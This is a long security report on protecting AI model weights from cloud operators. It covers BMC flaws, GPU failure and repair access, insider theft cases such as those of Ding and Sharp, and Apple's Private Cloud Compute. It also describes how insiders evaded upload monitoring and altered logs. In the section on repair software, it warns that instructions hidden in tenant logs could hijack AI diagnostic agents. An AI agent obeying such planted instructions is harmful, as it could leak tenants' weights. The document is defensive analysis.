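In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software. A BMC running this software can accept requests from its own server without a password. The flaw let an attacker elsewhere on the network make a request appear to come from that server, and then create an administrator account. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server for AI, and on an Asus server.

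Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence that attackers were using it. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA named no attacker or victim, so there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against a GPU cloud or to steal model weights. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-54085* (2026), a June 2026 entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, still lists the exploitation as confirmed.

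Server makers had to build AMI's fix into their own updates before the companies running the servers could install it. Installing it requires downtime, so a GPU cloud with every machine rented out has a reason to delay. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run MegaRAC, but could not determine how many had the fix.

On an unpatched server, this flaw gives administrative control to anyone who can reach the BMC's web interface. A network engineer could exploit it without a BMC password, and the BMC would have no employee login to record.

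Moore's 2026 research found many more ways in. His team confirmed 123 vulnerabilities, and runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected. Moore scanned the public internet and a sample of corporate networks for BMCs and similar management devices. His summary gives the share that an attacker could control without a password:

| Where the devices were | Devices | Using flaws known before | Including his new findings |
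|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 125,430 | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Internal networks | 130,448 | 8.3% | 29.2% |

The internet figures include decoys that imitate real devices, so the share of real devices at risk is probably higher. *Out of band, out of mind*, Kerner's report on Moore's DEF CON talk, gives somewhat different percentages. Kerner says that the internal sample came from runZero's customers, and that some affected devices controlled a million dollars of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password. The sample isn't specific to GPU clouds. The company sells tools for finding exposed devices, but it released its scanner as open-source software, so others can check the count.

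Most of Moore's 123 findings require a valid login, which reduces the risk from outsiders but not from operators, who already have logins. In 19 of the 22 product entries he compared, the firmware declares that the lowest privilege level is enough to open the host's text console. An account meant for reading temperatures might therefore be able to open a console, although Moore cautions that devices may enforce different limits from those the firmware declares.

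Passwords protect BMCs less than usual because many BMCs still accept IPMI, an older protocol. IPMI sends a hash computed from an account's password to anyone who names that account, before they log in. The recipient can then test guesses on their own computer without causing any failed logins. In July 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, and 24,650 of them gave out such hashes, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

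Lava also tested two machines at a US bare-metal GPU provider and recovered both passwords, which matched Supermicro's factory format. The provider closed the exposure after Lava reported it. Supermicro prints the factory password on a sticker on the chassis, so a technician at the rack could read it if nobody had changed it.

### Limiting what operators can do

NVIDIA advises companies to put BMCs on an isolated management network. Moore recommends a dedicated network port for each BMC and, where possible, a separate network segment, so that someone who takes over one controller can't easily attack the next. On some servers the BMC and the host share a port, and Kerner explains that after a reset the BMC can pick up an address on the wrong network.

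Tenants may also be able to reach the BMC from inside the server. *Too Close to the Metal* (Katchinskiy and Kadkoda, 2026) reports doing this from rented GPU servers. On some BMCs, the internal link gives the host's root account administrative control of the BMC without a password, so Moore advises turning the link off. These measures keep out tenants and strangers, but the staff who maintain the servers still need access to the management network.

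A BMC password that several staff share has the same drawbacks as a shared SSH key, so each operator should have their own account. Moore recommends a different username and password for each device. A provider can do both by storing the device passwords in a central system that each operator signs in to under their own name.

That system can also work as a broker, which connects to the BMC on the operator's behalf and allows only named actions. It could offer a fixed command for each job that SF Compute wants BMC access for, such as restarting or reinstalling a server, much as the Nitro Controller does. It should refuse access to the remote console or require a colleague's approval. The reinstall command should wipe the disks and use only an approved image, because an operator who could choose the image could start the server with software that copies the tenant's files. Nobody should be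 able to bypass the broker. Its administrators could reach every BMC, so their access needs a second person's approval too.

Signed firmware makes implants harder to install because the BMC rejects updates that the manufacturer has not signed, but not every BMC checks properly. Moore found one product that computed a checksum on a restored configuration file and then ignored the result, and another that read its verification key from a file users could replace. Signed firmware can also contain bugs, such as CVE-2024-54085, which was in AMI's own software.

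Reinstalling the firmware between tenants removes most implants, but the provider shouldn't rely on the BMC to confirm that the update worked. Moore describes iLOBleed, a rootkit (hidden malicious software) found on HPE controllers in 2021, which faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place. Checking the firmware with a separate chip, as Nitro servers do, avoids this problem. Neither signing nor reinstalling the firmware stops a current operator from misusing the BMC's normal functions while the tenant's model is running.

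Attestation protects the weights if an operator restarts the server with different software. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* recommends it for bare-metal servers. On these servers, a tenant's key service could check the startup measurements before decrypting the weights, as AWS's KMS can.

The tenant can run the attestation checks itself. *Supporting Security-Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) presents Bolted, a research prototype in which the tenant can supply the server's firmware, the attestation service and the key management. The tenant would also need to know whether the attestation measurements include the BMC's firmware. Even if they do, they describe how the server started, so they would not reveal an operator later using the BMC to read the weights from memory.

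## GPU failures and the need for hands-on repair

Training a large model usually requires every GPU in the job to work at once. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. A job on thousands of GPUs so stops far more often than any single GPU breaks, and each stop gives the provider's staff a reason to work on a machine that may hold a tenant's weights.

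### How often training stops

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a job on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times over 54 days. Planned maintenance and changes by Meta's staff caused 47 of the interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The text gives the GPU share of unexpected interruptions as 58.7 per cent, but the table beside it lists 268 GPU faults, which is 64 per cent, and prints the wrong percentage for the most common fault.

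*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faulty GPU processors had been the main cause in earlier runs, but after Meta fixed specific faults and removed bad GPUs, memory errors became the leading cause.

Few GPU clouds publish such counts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, estimated that the best operators of a cluster with 512 H100s, NVIDIA's main AI chip at the time, typically go seven days between failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's training run for OPT-175B, which used the previous generation of GPUs and restarted about every 14 hours.

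The figures are easier to compare per GPU. The per-GPU figure for Meta's 32,000-GPU job assumes the usual eight GPUs per server.

| Source | GPUs | Time between stops | Stops per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, on OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 1.7 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 0.5 |
| Patel and Nishball | 512 | 7 days | 0.3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |

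Studies that count errors instead of interruptions give much larger numbers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 older GPUs (A40s and A100s) logged 63,253 errors after the team merged identical messages that came within five seconds of each other. That is one error per 67 hours of server operation, but a single faulty GPU produced about 60 per cent of the errors. Without the worst GPUs, the interval is 190 hours.

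Delta's newer H100s logged few errors in their first months, but the university was barely using them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites another study in which each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100.

### From 16,000 GPUs to 100,000

The 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days averaged about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

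Salpekar and colleagues give a worse figure for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. Scaling up their own rate for 32,000 GPUs would give one about every 50 minutes. They don't explain the gap, but it may arise because a job that large spans several buildings and depends on more network equipment.

Estimates for the network alone vary even more. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that moves data between GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would stop within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports a much lower failure rate at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches failed each month. Among 100,000 links, that would be about two failures a day.

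At Meta, restarting a job of this size took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave the GPUs training for only eight minutes, or 44 per cent of the time. A company paying for 100,000 GPUs will want the provider to do whatever gets the job running again fastest.

### Which repairs need a person

Most interruptions do not require anyone to log in to a host. During the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 report, Meta needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, which is less than 1 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. The later job on 32,000 GPUs had 678 interruptions, 37 of them from numerical errors. These errors often required people to investigate, but Meta traced all 37 to seven hosts. Both runs therefore needed about one serious investigation per 100 interruptions. At 48 interruptions a day, somebody would have to investigate a host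 every two or three days.

These figures come from a company with its own tools, hardware and model, so a small GPU cloud would probably need people more often. They also seem to cover only getting the job running again. Somebody still had to replace the broken GPUs afterwards.

The access that each repair needs depends on the fault:

| Repair | Typical reason | Least access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
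| Restarting the job | A crashed program or a lost server | Automation that the tenant runs |
| Resetting a GPU | A memory error or a broken link between GPUs | A narrow API with a fixed reset command |
| Rebooting the server | A frozen GPU or operating system | A narrow API, or a power button for the tenant |
| Replacing the server | Faults that keep coming back | Automation, if a spare is free |
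| Updating firmware | A known bug | Automation that installs signed firmware |
| Cleaning, reseating or swapping a part | Dust on a fibre, a loose connector, a dead GPU | A pair of hands, with no login |
| Investigating an unexplained fault | Wrong results with no error message | Often a shell, preferably on a server without the tenant's data |

Patel and Nishball say that a hard reboot solves most common faults at GPU clouds, and that some providers give customers a button to do it themselves. On Delta, staff reboot the whole server even when only one GPU needs a reset, because resetting a single GPU means reloading drivers and other software. They wait for other jobs on the server to finish, reboot it and run a health check. A server that fails the check stays out of service until someone physically replaces the GPU.

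None of this requires shell access to a running host, but a person or some software has to notice the fault. One memory error on Delta continued for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset.

Work on cables and parts doesn't need a login either, but it puts a technician next to the machines. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks make this harder to manage. Nanos and colleagues describe how technicians locate a fault in such a rack. If one link fails, technicians suspect a pin or a trace on the backplane, the panel that connects the GPUs. If every link on one tray fails, they suspect the tray or its slot. They may then swap two trays to see whether the fault moves with the tray.

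A single fault can force the provider to empty the whole rack, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, technicians can replace a failed tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. This improves uptime but weakens security, because the technician is working in the rack while its other trays may still hold the tenant's weights in memory.

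### Faults that leave no error message

Some GPUs produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. NVIDIA's strongest standard test catches about 95 per cent of the common cases, according to Patel and Nishball, and the rest take a very long time to investigate.

In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to enormous values. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Investigations like this took several hours to several days.

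Someone had to look at the weights to find the bad server. Meta owns both the model and the servers, so this raises no question of trust between companies. On a rented cluster, the tenant's engineers can inspect the weights and tell the provider only which server to check, so the provider's staff don't need to see the weights.

A provider can also test the server without the tenant's model weights. Meta built a tool that runs the same small training job several times on one machine, with identical data and all sources of randomness switched off. If the saved results differ, the hardware is faulty. A provider could run this test on random weights after the tenant has moved its job elsewhere.

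Slow hardware is another fault that is hard to find because it still works, but it holds up thousands of other GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects timing data from every GPU and works out which one the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused faults that froze training jobs, it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. Sharing timing data is much safer than giving someone a shell, because the data shows when GPUs communicated but not the values they sent.

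### Uptime guarantees and scarce spares

Automation could therefore handle nearly all of these faults without giving anyone a login. Providers still have commercial reasons to let engineers log in.

Uptime guarantees give engineers a strong argument for being allowed to log in as root when doing so might save an hour. In 2025, Nanos and colleagues found that CoreWeave and Oracle had begun to guarantee that each 72-GPU rack would work 99 per cent of the time, with penalties if it didn't. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* claims that the company consistently achieves this. Over a 30-day month, the guarantee allows 7.2 hours of downtime. Bringing a rack back after replacing its backplane takes at least nine hours, so one such repair breaks the guarantee unless the provider has a spare rack. Other providers promise 95 per cent, which allows 36 hours.

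Spare GPUs give the provider more time to make repairs, but they are expensive. NVIDIA recommends running 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack and keeping the other eight, or 11 per cent, as spares or for less urgent work, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a month-long training job on 800 GPUs needed 160 spares if each recovery took 40 minutes, but only about 40 if each took five minutes. Faster repairs therefore save the provider money on spares, which makes slow approvals look costly.

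New hardware adds to the pressure because nobody has automated the repair of faults they haven't seen before. In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues reported that NVIDIA was only then releasing the firmware that made its 72-GPU racks stable, six or seven months after it shipped a version of them. In the meantime, it was creating debugging tools as problems came up. Meta had a similar experience with AMD's MI350X GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training interruptions they caused fell by more than half from its peak as Meta solved problems that appeared only at scale.

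Small providers may also be too busy repairing machines to build the tools that would make logins unnecessary. Patel and Nishball saw this at many GPU clouds in 2024. They also found that most handed over new clusters without first stress-testing them for a few weeks, which would have exposed weak parts early. On Delta, most serious memory errors occurred during testing. Longer testing would also help security, because engineers could log in freely before any tenant's weights arrived.

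### Repairing an empty server

The best argument against emergency logins is that a provider does not have to repair a server that still holds a tenant's data. It can move the job to a spare, wipe the broken server and then give engineers unrestricted access to it. An engineer with root on a wiped machine can't copy weights from it, but the provider should reinstall the system and firmware before another tenant uses the machine.

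Virtual machines make it easier to move work off a broken server, since the provider can start a new virtual machine on a spare. Software that tolerates failures also helps. Salpekar and colleagues divided a training job into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that when one GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others carry on. On about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. If the job can carry on without the broken server, the provider has time to get a second person's approval for the repair.

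Moving the job to new machines works less well when the fault isn't in the server. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, software bugs and communication timeouts accounted for 16 per cent of interruptions, and a software bug would recur there. The tenant can investigate most of these faults itself, because they occur in software it controls. A fault that appears only under the tenant's workload may vanish once the server is empty. AWS accepts the same drawback by debugging on separate hardware.

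A provider can't use this approach when it has no free servers, which may be common when demand for GPUs is high. If it has promised that nobody will log in, it would then have to leave failed GPUs idle, and it may be tempted to break the promise. A tenant could therefore ask how many spares the provider reserves for it, as well as who can log in.

### Failed parts and vendors' engineers

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with two AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month. If that rate refers to servers, a cluster of 1,000 would have 20 to 50 failures a month. Many of the failures IBM saw needed repair by the vendor. Sometimes the provider returns the entire server under warranty.

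Memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so a returned GPU should not contain weights. Drives keep data without power, and weights can end up on the drives inside GPU servers because providers use those drives to speed up loading. CoreWeave's storage system, for example, caches data there.

A provider may not be able to wipe a drive before returning it. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug made some drives switch to read-only mode. A technician can't overwrite such a drive, but the manufacturer might still be able to read it. The safest solution is to encrypt the drive from the start and keep the key somewhere else, as AWS does on its Nitro Cards. The provider can then make the data useless by destroying the key. Otherwise it should shred the drive, even if that means losing the warranty refund.

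Vendors' engineers may also need to examine a fault, either on the provider's premises or remotely. If an operator shares a root session with one of them, the engineer can see whatever the operator can, and the provider's background checks and access lists may not cover them. This matters much less if the provider has already wiped the server. If it hasn't, the tenant should at least get to approve the session.

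Vendors may also ask for crash files, which can include the weights. Error codes, temperatures and firmware versions are enough for many diagnoses and contain nothing secret.

Debugging tools are a less obvious route to the weights. According to Nanos and colleagues, a provider can repair racks much faster if it quickly adds new NVIDIA tools to its automation. But if a tool runs as root on every server, a provider that installs it in a hurry is trusting the vendor's release process with every tenant's weights. The tool should go through the same review and signing as the provider's own software.

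### Repair software with root access

Automating repairs removes people from the hosts, but software that logs in to every server as root gives as much access as a shared SSH key. An insider who can edit its scripts can use it to copy weights, and the servers' logs will show only what looks like routine activity by the repair program.

The risk is much smaller if the program that detects faults can read only hardware measurements, and the program that repairs them can carry out only a fixed set of actions, such as taking a server out of service, rebooting it or reinstalling an approved image. Someone who took over both programs could stop a tenant's job but couldn't read the job's memory.

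An insider might also fake a fault. Microsoft ties temporary access to an incident, and Google's strictest settings require an emergency, so an employee who can make a healthy server look broken can create a plausible reason to access it. Wiping the server before granting access defeats this trick. A provider could also watch for employees who repeatedly repair servers that turn out to be healthy.

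AI agents that diagnose faults need even tighter limits. A script runs the commands its author wrote, but an agent chooses its own, so giving it a shell is much like giving one to an engineer. An attacker could also hide instructions in the logs the agent reads, which contain text from tenants' programs. Requiring a person to approve each command may not help much if the agent issues commands faster than anyone can check them, or if the approver, like Microsoft's digital escorts, doesn't understand them. On hosts that hold weights, the agent should have only the fixed repair commands. It can have a shell on servers that the provider has already wiped.

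## What recorded insider cases show

No court case, company disclosure or major news report appears to describe a cloud operator copying a tenant's model weights. The closest documented cases involve a Google engineer, the administrator of a company's AWS account and support agents who took bribes. None of these people ran hosts for a cloud provider, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often operators steal. They can still help check whether the controls in the earlier sections would have stopped a real insider.

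### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's chips, servers and cluster software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, uploading more than 500 files in all.

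Ding needed nobody's approval to do this. Google had software that monitored certain transfers out of its network, but he copied the documents' contents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors alleged that this got the files past the monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

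Google did notice a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, and an investigator was questioning him by 8 December. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

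The signed statement did not stop Ding from downloading the stolen files to his own computer. Prosecutors showed at trial that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing.

Google's logs contained the evidence, but nobody found it until there was another reason to suspect him. Even the December alert took up to six days to lead to an interview, which would be far too late to stop a thief who can copy the weights in 13 minutes.

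Google's controls on production servers made no difference, because Ding took documents he could read on his laptop. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts might have stopped him, though this is probably awkward when the personal account is on Google's own cloud. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Limiting who could read them would have helped less than blocking uploads, because Ding's job would probably have put him on a much shorter list too.

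A terabyte of weights is too large to paste through a notes app. But a thief with access to a host could still use the same kind of destination as Ding, an account at a large cloud, which can receive data much faster than a home connection. A tenant can reduce this risk by limiting which outside accounts its servers can send data to.

Prosecutors alleged that Ding also had help from an intern, who scanned his Google badge several times while he was in China to make it look as though he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google used badge records to look for suspicious behaviour, so the scans put false data into its monitoring. The intern may have thought this was a small favour, and an approver could easily think the same about approving a friend's request.

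### An administrator who helped investigate his own theft

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a wireless equipment maker, which SecurityWeek identifies as Ubiquiti. He administered the company's AWS account and had credentials for its code on GitHub. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used that access to download gigabytes of confidential data.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how an employee hid his theft of company files. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed his sessions so that colleagues would appear responsible. While working on the team responding to the breach, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused, he published some of the stolen files.

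Sharp had hidden his home IP address behind a VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, his home internet connection failed during the theft, which exposed his real address. An FBI official said that "a simple technical glitch" had ended his plan. If the connection had not failed, Sharp might have remained on the team investigating the theft.

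Sharp was a customer's own administrator, like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example. No Amazon employee took part, so AWS's ban on staff logins was irrelevant. A rule that a second person must approve bulk downloads would have forced him to find an accomplice or trick a colleague. The company could also have sent its logs to a separate system that its AWS administrators could not change, which would have made it much harder for him to blame colleagues but would not have prevented the theft.

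The same access could have been enough to steal a model if the company had stored one in that account. Downloading a terabyte over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which gives defenders some time to respond. Copying it to another cloud account would probably be much faster.

After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an outsider had obtained root administrator access to the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell by about 20 per cent over two days, a loss of more than $4 billion. The story was plausible because an outsider with stolen credentials and an administrator using his own credentials can leave very similar records.

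### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, employed support agents overseas who could look up customers' records. Criminals bribed some of these agents to hand over the data of tens of thousands of customers, according to Weiss and Roberts (2025). The agents used access they needed for their work, and apparently could open a record without a colleague's approval.

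*Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had detected some of the improper access by support staff in the months before the extortion attempt and promptly dismissed those involved. The dismissals could not retrieve data that agents had already sold, and on 11 May 2025 Coinbase received a demand for $20 million from someone who claimed to have the records. The company expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

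The Coinbase breach did not expose customers' passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control their cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025). The thieves got names, addresses, images of identity documents and partial bank account numbers. Bribing a support agent is much less useful if the agent's tools can't reach the most valuable data, which is a good reason for a GPU cloud to give its support staff access only to hardware measurements.

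Checking each lookup against a support ticket, as Google does for some requests, would have limited how many records an agent could open. A bribed agent might get around this by having an accomplice file tickets in customers' names, but that takes effort and leaves more evidence.

Two-person approval would have given less protection here than it might seem to. In its filing to the US financial regulator, quoted by White, Coinbase said the attacker had paid "multiple contractors or employees". Someone who can bribe several agents in one support team may also be able to bribe a requester and an approver. Choosing the approver at random from a large group, or from a different office, would make this harder.

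### Whom recruiters approach

Employers often look for links to particular governments, but an engineer approached by a recruiter who hides who they work for, like those RAND describes, may not know of any such link.

Courts can struggle to establish whom an insider meant to help. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets. A provider running a background check before any theft, without the FBI's evidence, has much less information for judging intent.

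Pay is also a poor guide to insider risk. The Coinbase agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so a bribe that was small to the criminals could have exceeded an agent's annual pay. But Sharp earned close to $250,000. A Chinese company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Emails about the offer began around 13 June 2022, three weeks after his first upload, so a check for outside job offers on the day he started copying might have found nothing.

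Senior staff can be insider threats too. Peter Williams was general manager of a US defence contractor when he stole components of hacking tools and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In a company with two-person approval, someone at that level might well be an approver, or a manager whose request an engineer feels unable to refuse.

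RAND also points out that much insider risk is not malicious. An employee may approve a fraudulent request out of habit or lose a password to a phishing email. Microsoft's digital escorts could run a harmful command without understanding it. Screening for debts or divided loyalties won't identify these people, who may have neither. A tool that can only restart a server protects the weights whether the person using it is corrupt, careless or deceived.

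### What the thieves risked

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 11 months and 29 days. The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too little for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

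Sharp received six years and Williams more than seven, but their cases differ from a quiet theft by an engineer. Sharp pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI, and Williams sold his employer's secrets to a broker in Russia. An operator who copied weights without damaging anything or demanding a ransom might face something closer to Ding's sentence, although a court could value a frontier model much more highly than chip documents.

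The United States can also punish the buyers. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up programme that had funded it, and three firms linked to that programme. Sanctions may discourage companies that do business abroad, but they pose little threat to an intelligence service.

### Why no known theft of weights is weak evidence

Perhaps no cloud operator has ever copied a tenant's weights. Most operators are honest, and a thief may find it easier to take over a tenant administrator's account. But a theft could also have happened without the provider noticing, or without outsiders hearing about it.

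Copying weights leaves the originals in place and the model running, so the tenant has no missing file to report and someone has to notice the copying itself. This is hardest where employees share an SSH key or can read memory through the management controller. A record of no known thefts is therefore more reassuring at a provider that keeps complete transcripts of staff sessions and reviews them than at one that relies on a shared key.

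The known thieves also drew attention to themselves. Ding pitched a company to investors, Sharp sent a ransom note, and the criminals who bribed Coinbase's agents demanded $20 million. An intelligence service that wanted to study a model, or run it privately, would have no reason to draw attention to itself. The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against theft by people who would publish the weights or sell access to them, because the developer might recognise its own model.

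Companies that discover a theft may keep quiet about it. Sharp's false story cut his employer's market value by billions of dollars, and a GPU cloud could lose its biggest tenants over a real theft. Coinbase reported its breach in a public regulatory filing, but a privately owned GPU cloud might have to tell only the affected tenant, and then only if the contract required it. Prosecutions don't always identify the victim either; the Justice Department referred to Sharp's employer only as "Company-1".

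The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no operator has stolen model weights. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, and five had taken place, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that the public knew of none. The one in ten figure is only an assumption, but it would have to be much higher before the lack of known cases could rule out a handful of thefts.

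## Encrypting the workload against the operator: Apple Private Cloud Compute and confidential GPUs

A provider may never notice a theft of weights, so a tenant has good reason to want a control that doesn't depend on detecting one. With confidential computing, the operator can keep root on the host but can't use it to read the tenant's memory. The tenant then has to trust the chip makers and its own software more than the provider's staff.

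Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, answers requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple has published an unusually detailed design for keeping its own operators out of the service. The design protects users' requests rather than model weights, but an AI developer could use much of it.

### No shell, even in an outage

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why the company did not simply restrict its administrators' logins. Cloud staff generally use SSH during serious outages, and their actions are very hard to limit once they are connected. An administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data.

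Each PCC server, which Apple calls a node, therefore runs a cut-down operating system with no remote shell and no debugging tools. Staff can't add them later, because a node runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. The node also has no general-purpose logging, and can send out only records whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. These records give the reliability staff a small set of measurements. Apple allows no exception for emergencies, whereas Google keeps offline keys for lockouts.

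AWS makes similar claims about Nitro, but its customers have to trust AWS about the firmware beneath their instances. Apple has the user's device check the PCC software. Apple publishes a fingerprint of every PCC release in a public log that it can add to but cannot edit without detection. Before an iPhone sends a request, it gets an attestation from the node and looks for the node's software in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed the check can read it.

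If an Apple employee installed a version of the server software with a hidden login, its fingerprint would be missing from the log and no iPhone would send it any data. Apple could add the fingerprint, but would then have to publish the software for outsiders to inspect. For model weights, a key service such as AWS's KMS can make the equivalent check, releasing the decryption key only if attestation shows that the server is running approved software.

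Apple also makes it hard to target a particular user, but this would not help protect model weights. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from a node. To limit what such an attacker gets, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the device encrypts each request for only a few nodes. Someone who controls one node therefore gets a small share of requests from unknown people. But all the nodes that serve a model need the same weights, so an attacker could steal them from any of those nodes.

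### What outsiders can check

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it. A malicious release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although its fingerprint would stay in the log as evidence.

Researchers can run the Private Cloud Compute software in a virtual node on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can inspect releases, modify the software and check that the transparency log is consistent. Apple has also released the source code for some components, including those that create and check attestations and the one that filters logs. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with full privileges, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover. The virtual node uses a simulated version of Apple's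 security chip, so testing on it can't reveal flaws in the data centre hardware.

Since July 2025, Apple has also published quarterly reports from an independent auditor. The reports cover how Apple sets up nodes, verifies them and protects the information on them. They do not assess Apple's AI services.

In 2026, a security researcher working in the research programme's virtual environment found a serious flaw in the software that sets up PCC nodes, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw let him write files as root while a node started and send the node's telemetry, including data about its inference work, to his own server. Apple awarded him $150,000. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information. Insiders are more likely than outsiders to have that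 kind of network position.

An outsider found the flaw and Apple fixed it, which counts in favour of Apple's openness. The flaw also shows the limit of attestation, because the vulnerable code was Apple's own published software and would have passed a check that the node was running published software.

### Apple's nodes in Google's data centres

Until 2026, every PCC node was an Apple server in a data centre that Apple controlled. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple now has the same problem as an AI developer that rents servers, because another company's staff look after the machines.

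The new nodes use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, along with Titan, Google's security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop people with privileged access. Apple applies its ban on such access to all the software on the server, including the host system that Google would normally administer. Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

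Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a leaked signing key from one vendor would not be enough to pass off a tampered machine as genuine.

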